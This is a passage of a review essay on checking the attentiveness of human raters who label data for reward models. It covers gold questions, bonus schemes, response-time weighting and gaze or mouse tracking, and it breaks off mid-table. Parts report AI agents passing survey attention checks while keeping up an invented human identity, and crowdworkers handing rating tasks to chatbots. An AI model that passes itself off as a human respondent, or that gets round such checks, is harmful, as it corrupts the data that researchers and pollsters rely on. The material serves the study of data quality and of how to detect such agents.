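Liu and colleagues conclude that gold questions are better at identifying good raters. The direction of the result makes sense, but the experiment is too small to establish it. With only seven pairs per rater, one mistake changes a rater's accuracy by 14 points. The two gaps differ by 4 points, but chance alone would give that difference a standard error of about 5 points, even if each group of 45 had split evenly between passing and failing, which gives the most precise comparison.

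In the published version of the task, the sentence added to the instructed item about the ex tells raters to select the response that lists ways to hurt the person, although their general instructions were to choose the safer response. A rater who read both responses closely but overlooked the added sentence would fail, while one who noticed it could pass without reading either response.

If the raters who passed the gold questions read every pair, and the extra mistakes of those who failed all came from random guessing, then the raters who failed still judged about 74% of the ordinary pairs properly. Discarding all their work would then remove far more good comparisons than bad ones. Some raters who passed may not have been reading either, because someone clicking at random gets two gold questions right a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens of gold questions,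 or up to a hundred.

A deeper problem is that the selection method uses a reward model to choose the questions that test its own raters. The reward model was trained on earlier comparisons, so it has also learned any shortcuts that the earlier raters took. If it scores responses higher for being long, it will tend to be most confident about pairs in which the longer response has other advantages too, and a rater who always picks the longer response will do well on the test. When the reward model is confident but wrong about a pair, a careful rater's correct answer is marked wrong. Training the next reward model on comparisons from the raters who pass would make it more like the last one.

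Expert review can catch some of these mistakes, but only among the pairs that the reward model selected. The certain pairs are also easy by design. In the pair about the ex, a rater can tell which response is safer from the first sentence of each, so passing requires very little reading.

The experiment can't measure how serious the circularity is, because the circularity also affects the outcome measure. The researchers used only ordinary pairs where a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 0.9, so the accuracy figures describe easy pairs. Wu's experiment with reversed labels suggests that mistakes on close pairs do the most damage, and this study doesn't show whether raters who pass gold questions are any more accurate on close pairs. Even some of the supposedly easy pairs are debatable. In one, both responses explain how to embarrass a political opponent, and an attentive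 rater could reasonably choose either.

### What happens when pay depends on passing

Companies can use gold questions to motivate raters as well as to remove them. Liu and colleagues analyzed a scheme in which raters earn a bonus if they do well enough on n gold questions. Each rater chooses a level of effort, θ, between 0 and 1, which the company can't observe. In one version of the model, θ is the share of comparisons that the rater judges properly, and the rest are coin flips. In another, it changes the Bradley-Terry formula to

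P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ × (r_A − r_B)),

so that an effort of 1 gives the usual formula and an effort of 0 gives a coin flip. The company estimates θ from the gold questions and pays the bonus if the estimate reaches a pass mark, τ.

If a rater's effort stayed fixed above the pass mark, the chance of an unlucky failure would fall exponentially with the number of gold questions. If 25 questions gave the rater a 10% chance of missing the bonus, 100 would give roughly a 0.01% chance. But with so little risk of failing, the rater can try a bit less hard and lose almost nothing in expected pay. As the test becomes more precise, the rater's best choice of effort moves down towards the pass mark.

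The calculation is easiest when the estimate of θ follows a normal distribution with variance 1/n. The chance of earning the bonus is then Φ(√n × (θ − τ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The rater stops adding effort at the point where a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

W × √(n/2π) × exp(−n(θ − τ)²/2) = E′(θ)

Here W is the bonus and E′(θ) is the burden of a little more effort. The factor √n on the left grows as the company adds questions, while E′(θ) on the right stays about the same, so the exponential has to shrink to compensate. This happens when θ − τ is roughly √(log n / n), which is about 0.21 with 100 questions and 0.03 with 10,000.

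At this margin, the chance of missing the bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 gold questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 1,000 in the fixed-effort example. Liu and colleagues proved that this rate holds for a broad class of models and that no bonus scheme of this type can guarantee a faster one.

The model assumes that raters dislike uncertain pay and want compensation for it, so the risk of missing the bonus costs the company money. The company's loss, compared with an ideal case where it could dictate effort, shrinks at the same slow rate. If raters didn't mind risk, a single gold question would be enough.

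The company could instead pay in proportion to performance on the gold questions, with no pass mark. Pay then depends less on luck, and the loss shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, but the company has less control over how much effort raters choose to make.

These results depend on raters knowing the pass mark, adjusting their effort precisely and being unable to tell which questions are gold. Few people doing a short task for £1 meet these conditions, although someone who works for the same vendor for months may come close. The Prolific experiment doesn't test the theory, since it offered everyone the same bonus. Still, it is sensible for a company with a good enough test to expect about as much effort as the pass mark requires, and so to set the mark at the effort it wants rather than the minimum it could tolerate.

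### What a pass shows when an AI can answer

All these checks work only if people who aren't reading sometimes get the answer wrong, which no longer holds if they have an AI read and answer for them.

Crowdworkers started using language models for their tasks soon after chatbots became popular. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) repeated an older summarization task on Mechanical Turk. They used keystrokes and a text classifier to estimate that 33–46% of workers had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the share at about 30% when workers had no instructions about using AI. Asking them not to use it and making it less convenient cut the share by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were of high quality, but they resembled each other.

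In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completed entire surveys. According to the abstract, reproduced in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), the agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also kept its answers consistent with each other and with an invented identity. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that 10 to 52 AI-generated responses would have been enough to flip the predicted winner in seven major polls before the 2024 US election.

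Gordon's test at Prolific gave a lower figure. Five AI agents took the survey 25 times each and passed the attention checks 68% of the time, compared with 86% for the human participants. Most of the agents' failures came from one that Prolific had built, and some of the commercial agents did better than the humans.

On either figure, passing an attention check is almost no evidence that a human answered. Suppose 10% of respondents are AI agents. With Gordon's pass rates, agents make up 8% of those who pass. With Westwood's pass rate for agents and Gordon's for humans, they make up 11%, slightly more than before the check.

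Gold questions have the same weakness. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models, the researchers' human annotators and 165 crowdworkers on text annotation tasks. The language models agreed with the human annotators about as often as those annotators agreed with each other, while the crowdworkers agreed with the annotators less often. A right answer is therefore not evidence that a human gave it, and may even suggest that a language model did.

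The rule that requires five correct gold questions out of five can favor raters who use AI. If 10% of raters hand every task to an AI that gets 99% of gold questions right, and the rest are attentive people who get 95% right, AI-answered work rises to 12% of what the company accepts. Choosing the questions by reward-model certainty probably makes this worse, because a reward model is itself a language model and is likely to be most certain where other language models would agree with it.

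Some of these AI-written labels may well be more accurate than a tired rater's. A company might prefer them for questions of fact, though it could get them more cheaply by asking the AI directly. The larger concern for a reward model is that many raters are likely to consult the same few chatbots. Errors and biases would then be correlated across raters, as they are when raters share a shortcut, and collecting more labels wouldn't average them out.

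Researchers who collect data from crowdworkers know about the problem but have no reliable solution. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had seen answers that they believed an AI had written. Among those who had anticipated the problem and taken precautions, 61% had used attention checks. This doesn't prove that the checks failed to help, because the survey only asked about precautions if the researcher had noticed AI use. But the checks clearly hadn't eliminated it. (Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using AI for parts of the survey itself.)

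### How common are AI agents among paid respondents?

Estimates from 2026 of how many respondents are AI agents vary widely. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and co-authors recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and applied Prolific's detection tool. It flagged 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1% on any other platform. The flagged responses were mostly poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Differences in human answer quality between types of platform were several times larger than any effect of AI.

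*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI-detection tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people the researchers tested in person. The Association for Psychological Science article gives rates of 6% for Prolific, 10% for CloudResearch and 40% for Mechanical Turk.

If we subtract the false alarms seen in person and assume that the tests catch every AI, about 4% of the Prolific sample would be AI agents, still well above 1%. But people who take a test in front of a researcher are probably more careful than people at home, so some of the remaining failures could be ordinary inattention. In both studies, Mechanical Turk, the source of most of Anthropic's early comparisons, was much worse than the alternatives.

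There is also confusion in this debate between different kinds of AI use. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who get help from AI, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them a link, and agents that operate on a platform without human involvement. They argue that Westwood only demonstrated the second, and that an agent on a well-run platform would also need a credible account history. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their letter, and two of them have ties to Prolific, but the distinction is still useful. For comparisons, the most likely case is probably a real person with a verified account who gets help from AI, and we can learn little about how often that happens from evidence about autonomous agents.

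Mechanical Turk and Prolific both prohibit the use of AI to complete tasks, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*. CloudResearch requires a government ID and a matching selfie on its Connect platform, and monitors how participants behave during a task. Prolific also verifies identities, and Bradley promises researchers twice the cost of any response found to come from an AI agent.

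Prolific's tool correctly classified every AI agent and every human in the company's test. But in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objects that nobody outside the company can verify this, since it hasn't given external researchers access to the tool. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, also finds that no platform's countermeasures have been independently validated against people trying to defeat them.

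### Looking for AI answers in multiple-choice data

Most methods for recognizing AI-written answers examine text, but a rater's comparison may be a single click. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that works for such comparisons. The company first collects an AI's answers to the same questions. It then measures how much each rater's answers match other raters' answers beyond what the AI's answers explain.

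Suppose the AI picks response A in 100 pairs. People who read the responses will still prefer B in some of those pairs, and they will tend to agree on which ones, because they notice the same problems with A. The answers of a rater who copies the AI or clicks at random won't show this pattern. Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove that their score works under certain conditions, and report that it is robust at finding low-effort cheating in real crowdsourced datasets.

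The method needs no gold questions, so nobody has to decide in advance which answers are right. But it rewards raters for disagreeing with the AI in the same ways as other raters, so it would give a low score to a careful rater who happens to agree with the AI or whose tastes nobody else shares.

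## Does a fast answer mean a careless one?

Unlike planted questions, response times can be recorded for every comparison without adding to the rater's work. Survey researchers have long used them to look for "speeding", or answering so quickly that the person is unlikely to have read the question.

### Where to set the limit

A fixed cut-off discards every answer that took less than, say, 15 seconds. It is easy to apply, but it treats two one-line responses the same as two essays.

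A relative cut-off adapts to the material or to the person. If the median time raters spend on a pair is 90 seconds, a company might discard answers that took less than a third of that, or 30 seconds. But the median comes from the same raters, so it falls if many of them rush. Using each rater's own median allows for people who read quickly, but it also protects people who always rush. Someone with a median of 12 seconds would lose only the answers that took less than 4 seconds.

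A company can also calculate a minimum answer time from the length of the text. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. At that speed, a prompt and two responses totaling 356 words take about 90 seconds to read. A rater who answers after 10 seconds would have had to read more than 2,100 words a minute to finish the text.

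A floor of 90 seconds would still be too strict, because many people read faster than average. According to *Does reading speed matter?*, most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, which gives 71 to 122 seconds for this comparison. The same article puts the fastest confirmed speed with comprehension at no more than 800 words a minute, reached only with a laboratory display that showed the words one after another in the same place so readers didn't have to move their eyes. At that speed, the comparison takes 27 seconds, so a rater who answers sooner has almost certainly not read all of it.

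An attentive rater may decide after reading a small part of the text, and a person reading at average speed covers about 40 words in ten seconds. Some raters already know part of the text. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, typed the prompts themselves.

### How well speed predicts quality

People who answer quickly seem to give somewhat worse answers on average. In a study by Oppenheimer and colleagues, participants who failed the attention check finished about 20% sooner than those who passed. But even with that difference in averages, many careful people could be quick and many careless people could be slow.

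*Racing the Clock* (2021) argues that survey researchers should stop sorting people into only two groups, fast and attentive, because some people are slow and inattentive. It proposes an algorithm that groups respondents by how their times vary across questions. The same idea could help when raters compare responses, since an attentive rater should usually spend longer on longer responses. A rater whose times are unrelated to length looks suspicious even if their average time is normal.

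In one recent labeling project, speed was almost unrelated to quality. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled the sentiment of tweets. The median gap between their submissions fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Yet the gaps were nearly identical whether all three people agreed on a tweet, two agreed or none did. Removing labels with gaps under 10 seconds would have kept most of the training batch and discarded most of the sixth, with no obvious benefit. However, tweets are short, so people can't save much time by skipping the text. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of quality, and the labelers' runs of identical labels grew longer as the project went on.

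A fast answer gives more reason to doubt a rater's attention when the texts are long. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared 60 pairs of stories on six dimensions. Each story was roughly 500 words long, so reading a pair takes nearly four minutes at 260 words a minute, Brysbaert's average for fiction. The raters' median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest rater would have had to read more than 550 words a minute to finish both stories in 108 seconds, even if the ratings took no time.

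The researchers kept the data of one unusually fast rater, an English major who read professionally and worked at a steady pace. Removing this person changed the overall win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 points, which reassured them further. But removing a rater who never read the stories could have had the same effect. If six attentive raters pick one system 60% of the time and a seventh flips coins, removing the seventh changes the result by 1.4 points. Someone who skimmed every story would also work at a steady pace. The rater's profession is better evidence of careful reading than the steady pace or the small change in win rates.

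### Why a strong preference can produce a fast answer

Psychologists can explain fast answers without assuming carelessness. In the drift-diffusion model, a person choosing between A and B keeps a running total of the evidence. The total starts at zero, rises with evidence for A, falls with evidence for B, and fluctuates at random. The person chooses A when the total reaches an upper boundary and B when it reaches a lower one.

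The drift, v, is the average speed at which the total moves. To apply the model to preference learning, researchers set v equal to the reward gap, r_A − r_B. A rater who finds A much better therefore reaches the upper boundary quickly, while a rater who finds the responses about equal takes longer to reach either boundary.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, place the boundaries at +1/2 and −1/2. With random fluctuations of a standard size, this gives

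P(A preferred to B) = σ(v)

mean decision time = tanh(v/2) / (2v),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The first formula is just the Bradley-Terry model. The drift-diffusion model makes the same predictions about choices and adds a prediction about time, here in arbitrary units.

To combine the two, we can record each choice as the boundary that the rater reached, +1/2 for A and −1/2 for B. The mean of these values is σ(v) − 1/2, which equals tanh(v/2)/2. Dividing it by the mean decision time gives v. (If we record the choices as +1 and −1 instead, the result is 2v.)

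| Reward gap, v | A wins | Mean decision time | Mean signed choice | Choice divided by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.12 | 0.48 | 4 |

Decision times are much more informative about strong preferences than about weak ones. Increasing the gap from 0 to 1 shortens the mean time by only 8%, which would be hard to notice among the random variation. Choices are less informative when preferences are strong. A wins 98.2% of the time with a gap of 4 and 99.8% with a gap of 6, so telling these gaps apart from votes alone would take hundreds of labels. Over the same range, the mean time falls by almost a third, from 0.12 to 0.08.

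### Training on response times

ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues' method, uses only the order of raters' response times. It sorts comparisons into groups, for example by rater, so that it never ranks a quick reader's times against a slow reader's. Within each group, it treats faster answers as signs of stronger preferences and trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the scores of the two options.

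The smallest useful group has two comparisons. Let s₁ be the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses in the faster one, and s₂ the gap in the slower one. Training maximizes

P = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1).

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which has to come last in the ranking. This pushes both real gaps above zero. If both gaps start at zero, the derivative of log P is 2/3 for the faster answer and 1/6 for the slower one, while the Bradley-Terry loss would give each of them 1/2. So the faster answer initially has four times as much influence on the reward model as the slower one.

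On synthetic tasks, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of the Bradley-Terry model with 61–83% of the data. The response times were simulated on the assumption that stronger preferences lead to faster answers, and no simulated raters answered without considering the options. Each full training set had only 50 comparisons. The gain was smallest when the times came from a drift-diffusion model, where accuracy with all the data rose from 76.3% to 77.7%.

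Kaufmann and colleagues then tried human response times from MultiPref, comparing answers only if they came from the same rater and involved texts of similar length. With these times, ResponseRank's reward model scored 47.2% on RewardBench 2, against 52.6% for Bradley-Terry. It scored 47.7% with a random order in place of the times, so the human times were no more useful than random numbers. ResponseRank can work with human data, since it reached 55.6% when it used agreement among four raters to measure preference strength.

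The researchers suspect that response times failed as a measure of attentiveness because they included the time MultiPref raters spent judging specific qualities and writing justifications. Text length also mattered, since within a typical rater's answers, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with the consensus among raters.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the times themselves as well as their order. They put the boundaries at +1 and −1, so the mean choice, recorded as +1 or −1, divided by the mean time equals the reward gap. In practice, a pair may have only one answer, and a single time is a poor estimate of the mean. They therefore begin with a rough estimate of the reward gap, r₀, and a predicted time, t. They then choose the reward gap r that minimizes the average of

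(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²,

where Y is the choice and T is the observed decision time. If we rearrange the terms, t appears only in the product t × (r₀ − r). A mistake in the predicted time therefore does little harm as long as the rough estimate is close to the true gap.

For linear reward models, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error when learning from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error when response times are included grows only polynomially. Their experiments support the method, but none used human response times. In the most realistic one, they took prompts and images from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset, and used another model's scores to simulate both the choices and the times.

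*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to learn how strongly raters hold differing preferences. If 60 raters slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B, a count of votes favors A, though the average preference may favor B. If faster answers mean stronger preferences, response times can reveal this difference in strength without anyone having to identify the raters. The researchers tested their method on simulated times and on 13,793 decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later.

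Sun and colleagues want a model to infer a new person's preferences from a few example choices, without retraining. They prove that a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, can stay wrong about some people no matter how many choices it sees, and that including response times removes this error. Adding simulated response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small older language model, from 69.4% to 87.5% on an unfamiliar type of person, but lowered it slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%, on familiar types. They also used real response times from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods.

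The tests with human times had quite different results:

| Study | What people chose between | With times | Without times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Chatbot responses | 47.2% | 52.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | Pairs of foods | 70.5% | 63.1% |
| Echenique and colleagues | Money now or later | 0.998 | 0.993–0.994 |

The figures for foods are accuracies on unfamiliar people after 16 example choices. The figures for money are cosine similarities, which measure how closely the direction of the estimated preferences matches the target, where 1 is a perfect match. The improvement for money reduces the angle between the two directions from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6.

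Response times helped in the two experiments where people could take in the options at a glance, but not in the third, where people had to read. Reading is a likely reason, though the experiments also differ in many other ways, so they can't prove it. Suppose every answer in the drift-diffusion example also includes one unit of reading time, which is four times the mean decision time for a tie. Dividing choice by time then gives 0.19 for a gap of 1 and 0.43 for a gap of 4, so the larger gap looks only 2.3 times as large. The mean signed choices already differ by a factor of 2.1, so the times add very little.

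A company could subtract the reading time from the response time if it knew how long the rater spent reading. Sawarni and colleagues treat the time before the decision begins as a known constant, but they note that in language tasks it may depend on the text. It also depends on the reader and how much of the text they chose to read.

### How the same click can count for more or for less

A time filter gives an extremely fast answer a weight of zero. Methods that treat speed as strength give it extra weight, and the formula of Echenique and colleagues shows how much. They multiply each choice, recorded as +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on its decision time, and then average the results. With the boundaries at +1 and −1, the mean decision time for a tie is 1, and the weights are as follows:

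| Decision time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

An answer that takes a tenth of the mean time for a tie counts nearly 60 times as much as one that takes the mean time. This weighting is correct if every rater follows the drift-diffusion model, because a fast answer is then much more likely when the preference is strong. But if the answer was fast because the rater clicked without reading, the method gives the most weight to data that should count least.

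Fast clicks at random would cancel out on average, though they would add a lot of noise. Shortcuts are more dangerous. Suppose that 95% of raters read both responses and prefer the shorter one by a gap of 0.3, so about 65% of them choose it. The other 5% click on the longer response after 0.1 units of time. The shorter response still wins 61% of the votes, but the weighted average is

0.95 × 0.3 − 0.05 × 9 = −0.165,

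which puts the longer response ahead. In a plain count of votes, it would take about 23% of raters using this shortcut to reverse the result. (The calculation assumes that we know where the boundaries are. The full method estimates them from the times, mostly the shortest ones, so instant clicks would distort that estimate too.)

The drift-diffusion model can represent some kinds of haste, such as a rater settling for less evidence, by placing the boundaries closer together. With a gap of 4 and boundaries at ±0.5, a rater takes 0.12 units of time on average and picks the better response 98% of the time. With a gap of 1 and boundaries at ±0.35, the average time is also 0.12, but the rater picks the better response only 67% of the time. Telling these cases apart would take many answers from the same rater to the same pair, and raters rarely see a pair even twice.

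Echenique and colleagues assume that all raters share the same boundaries, but acknowledge that caution may vary in practice. Results on MultiPref hint at this problem. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked answers by time without separating the raters, the reward model did worse on MultiPref's own test set than one trained with a random order. One explanation they suggest is that consistently fast raters give poor labels, which the method then wrongly treats as strong preferences.

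### Telling a rushed answer from an easy one

Gold questions can help separate these explanations. Fast answers should be right more often than slow ones if they come from clear preferences, but only about half the time if they come from random clicking. Both can happen in the same dataset, for instance if the fastest answers are guesses and the moderately fast ones are the most accurate. Such opposite effects could have cancelled out in MultiPref, so its weak correlation between time and consensus doesn't show that speed is uninformative. A company would learn more by plotting accuracy against time.

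A reading-speed floor is a sensible first step. The company could set aside answers below the floor and use time as a measure of strength only above it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* suggests flagging judgments that follow abnormally fast reading as possibly low in quality. But a floor penalizes raters who had good reason to stop early, and it doesn't catch anyone who leaves the page open while doing something else or waiting for a chatbot to answer. Raters who know about the floor can also wait until they have passed it. Even if the floor doesn't make anyone read, waiting costs raters money when pay is per task, so the floor may still make rushing less profitable.

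Comparing times within one rater's answers removes stable differences in reading speed and caution. It can't identify a rater who never reads, because half of that person's random clicks are still faster than the other half, and ResponseRank would treat the faster ones as stronger preferences. Fatigue causes a similar problem, because if a rater speeds up towards the end of a shift, the late answers look like strong preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest also grouping answers by session, which would help with changes between sessions but not within them.

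A third approach is to estimate the probability that each answer was careful. Like one of Liu and colleagues' models of effort, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats a share η of a rater's answers as careful and the rest as coin flips. Its model doesn't include response times, but we can add them. If f(t) is the distribution of times for careful answers and g(t) is the distribution for careless ones, then

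P(careful | t) = η f(t) / (η f(t) + (1 − η) g(t)).

Suppose that 90% of answers to the 356-word comparison are careful, and that the median time is 90 seconds for careful answers and 10 seconds for careless ones. Assume also that both distributions are log-normal, with about two thirds of the times within a factor of 1.65 of the median. An answer that takes 10 seconds then has less than a 0.1% chance of being careful. The chance is 20% at 20 seconds and 90% at 30 seconds, so the formula works like a cut-off with a gradual transition.

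These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that careful raters almost never answer quickly. If careful raters instead answer one comparison in ten as quickly as careless raters do, because the better response is obvious, the chance that a 10-second answer is careful rises from less than 0.1% to 47%. The response times alone might not show that the assumption is wrong, since they would still cluster around 10 and 90 seconds.

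Gold questions would reveal this. If careful raters never made mistakes, about 74% of the 10-second answers would be right, compared with 50% if all of those answers were guesses. But companies choose gold questions for their clear answers, so careful raters can answer a larger share of them quickly than of ordinary comparisons. A 10-second answer to a close pair therefore deserves less trust than the accuracy of 10-second answers to gold questions suggests.

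## Can gaze and mouse movements show that a rater is engaged?

Response time alone can't distinguish a rater who spends 90 seconds reading two responses from one who leaves them on the screen unread for that long. Records of where raters look, scroll and move the mouse contain evidence of attention that could reveal the difference, but that evidence is weaker and harder to interpret than one might expect.

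### The first interface logs

In *Instrumenting the Crowd*, Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011) described a script that logs a crowdworker's clicks, key presses, scrolling, mouse movements and switches to other windows. They imagined two people tagging the same picture. The careful one types a tag, scrolls back to the picture and pauses before typing the next, while the lazy one types both tags without looking up. They suggested that an employer who saw only these logs could weight the two workers' judgments accordingly.

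They tried the script on three jobs on Mechanical Turk. In the first, workers picked out the nouns in a list of 40 words. A model used scrolling, mouse movement and the difference between logged and reported working time to predict whether a submission would be at least 80% accurate. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 63% for always predicting success. In the second, workers tagged images, and a model detected cheating with 93% accuracy, only 8 percentage points above the 85% it would have scored by flagging nobody.

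The logs were least useful for the third job, reading a passage and answering nine questions about it, which is the job most like judging chatbot responses. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.26, so the logs explained about 7% of the variation among 63 submissions. This is unsurprising, since the script records what people do with their hands, and reading requires little hand movement.

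A worker's identity was much more informative than their mouse movements. In the noun task, the correlation with accuracy rose from 0.33 to 0.89 when the model also used each worker's identity. But a company can only use identity this way after it has scored some of that person's earlier work.

Logs also can't show what a rater does in another window. Someone who leaves the page for a minute may be checking a fact, asking a chatbot or reading email. Copying text is ambiguous too. Many successful workers in the reading task copied one of their answers from the passage, but a rater who copies a response today may be pasting it into a chatbot.

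### How precisely each method locates attention

Laboratory eye trackers estimate where on the screen a person is looking, often 60 to 250 times a second. Software groups these estimates into fixations, the short pauses during which the eyes take in information. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) measured an average error of 0.76 degrees, or about 8 millimeters on a screen 60 centimeters away. This is easily accurate enough to tell which of two pictures someone is looking at, but the error can exceed the distance between two lines of text.

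Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the gaze of 24 people reading chatbot responses. The recorded gaze sometimes drifted up or down onto the wrong line, so they wrote rules to move it back. They also showed a cross before each response to check the tracker's accuracy. They still had to replace two participants because the gaze in some of those participants' recordings was too far from the text.

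Even a perfect eye tracker wouldn't show exactly which words a person had read. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) cites research finding that people reading English take in information from 14 or 15 letter spaces to the right of the point they are looking at and 3 or 4 to the left. They can therefore read many words without looking directly at them. Participants in the OASST-ETC study skipped 51% of words on average, so a rater whose gaze never lands on half of the words may be reading normally.

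Webcams are far cheaper and let raters work at home. *WebGazer*, a free program, estimates gaze from the camera image after the user calibrates it. But *Tracing How Annotators Think* rejects webcams because their frame rate and calibration are usually too poor to capture the small eye movements of reading. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used WebGazer anyway, with large text and wide line spacing to reduce the effect of errors. They recorded the estimated gaze position and the mouse position about ten times a second.

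A fourth method, which needs no camera, blurs all the text except for a small area around the cursor, so raters have to move the mouse along each line to read it. The page records which words they uncover and for how long. The blurring also makes reading slower and less natural. In a pilot study for *Tracing How Annotators Think*, 20 of 68 participants commented on the mouse tracking. Eight were positive, some because the small window helped them focus, and seven complained that it slowed them down.

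Cursor-revealed text is particularly good at detecting raters who read nothing. If the cursor never touches a response, the rater can't have read it there. The other methods are less conclusive, because a webcam may misplace the gaze and people can read a short response without scrolling or moving the mouse.

### Does more reading mean better judgment?

*Tracing How Annotators Think* used the cursor method to build a dataset called PreferRead. It contains 1,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, each judged by three raters. The 300 raters were native English speakers on Prolific. The researchers counted a word as read if the cursor stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds.

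On average, raters read 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of the words in the prompts. They skipped more of the response they later rejected, and most of the skipped words were near the ends of responses. In 54% of judgments, raters returned to a part of the page they had already read. They reread the response they chose in 38% of judgments and the one they rejected in 25%. In 18%, they looped back and forth between the two responses.

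Rereading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, and looping was more common among those who disagreed. Other measures differed as follows:

| Measure | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Moves between parts of the page | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |

These results count against a simple rule that gives more weight to raters who read more. The difference in the share of words read was too small to be meaningful, and the raters who disagreed read more slowly. A company that gave extra weight to slow readers would have favored judgments slightly less likely to match another rater's.

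The most plausible explanation is that difficult pairs cause both slow reading and disagreement. Suppose that half of all pairs are easy, with 80% agreement and a reading time of 300 milliseconds per word. The other half are difficult, with 50% agreement and a reading time of 350 milliseconds per word. The average would then be 319 milliseconds among raters who agreed and 336 among those who disagreed, which is close to the real figures. Every rater in this example is equally careful, so the difference in speed does not reflect a difference in attention. Comparing raters who judged the same pair would remove this effect.

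The difference in reading time is also tiny compared with the variation among judgments. A thousand comparisons with three raters each give 3,000 pairs of raters, so the reported test implies a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation. If we picked one agreement and one disagreement at random, the disagreement would have the slower reading only about 53% of the time.

The results for rereading and looping are also hard to turn into a rule, because a rater can't loop without rereading. A rater who returns to a response once may be making a careful final check, while one who returns several times may be undecided. The paper suggests that companies could flag raters who reread repeatedly as unsure of their answers, even though rereading was associated with agreement overall.

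PreferRead also has no independent measure of quality. The researchers interpret the link between rereading and agreement as a sign that deliberate review improves judgments. But raters can also agree because they use the same shortcut, or disagree despite being careful because their tastes differ. Agreement was fairly low anyway, with a chance-corrected score of 0.25. Gold questions would have shown whether the raters who reread were more accurate.

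We can't learn much from these results about raters who read nothing. Before the analysis, the researchers removed the 1.9% of judgments in which raters had read less than a tenth of the words, and the remaining raters knew that they had to uncover the text with the mouse. The results therefore don't show that reading is unimportant, and a company could still reasonably reject judgments on responses that the rater never uncovered. For raters who stop early, *Tracing How Annotators Think* suggests adding comprehension questions about the later parts of responses.

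### Evidence of preference is not evidence of attention

Most work on gaze and reward models tries to predict which response a person prefers. This is easy to confuse with measuring attention because both use the same recordings, but a model can accurately predict a choice that the rater made carelessly.

Papadopoulos and colleagues had 30 people choose between two AI-generated images, 60 times each. At first, people divided their gaze evenly between the images. In the last second or so before the decision, their gaze shifted towards the image they were about to choose, and by the moment of decision they were looking at it about 80% of the time. The last image they looked at alone predicted their choice with 76% accuracy. The other gaze measures predicted it with 68% accuracy.

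These figures show that gaze contains information about choices. They don't show that the choices were careful, because someone who picks an image on a whim may also look at it before answering. Mouse data has the same problem. A rater who clicks at random still has to move the mouse to the chosen button, and a model could predict the choice from that movement even if the rater read nothing.

Chang and colleagues tested whether gaze and mouse movements could predict preferences between chatbot responses. Workers on Mechanical Turk picked topics from Wikipedia, asked at least three questions about each and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. In 695 cases, they compared two responses side by side. The researchers then trained models to predict the workers' choices:

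| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and responses | 55% |
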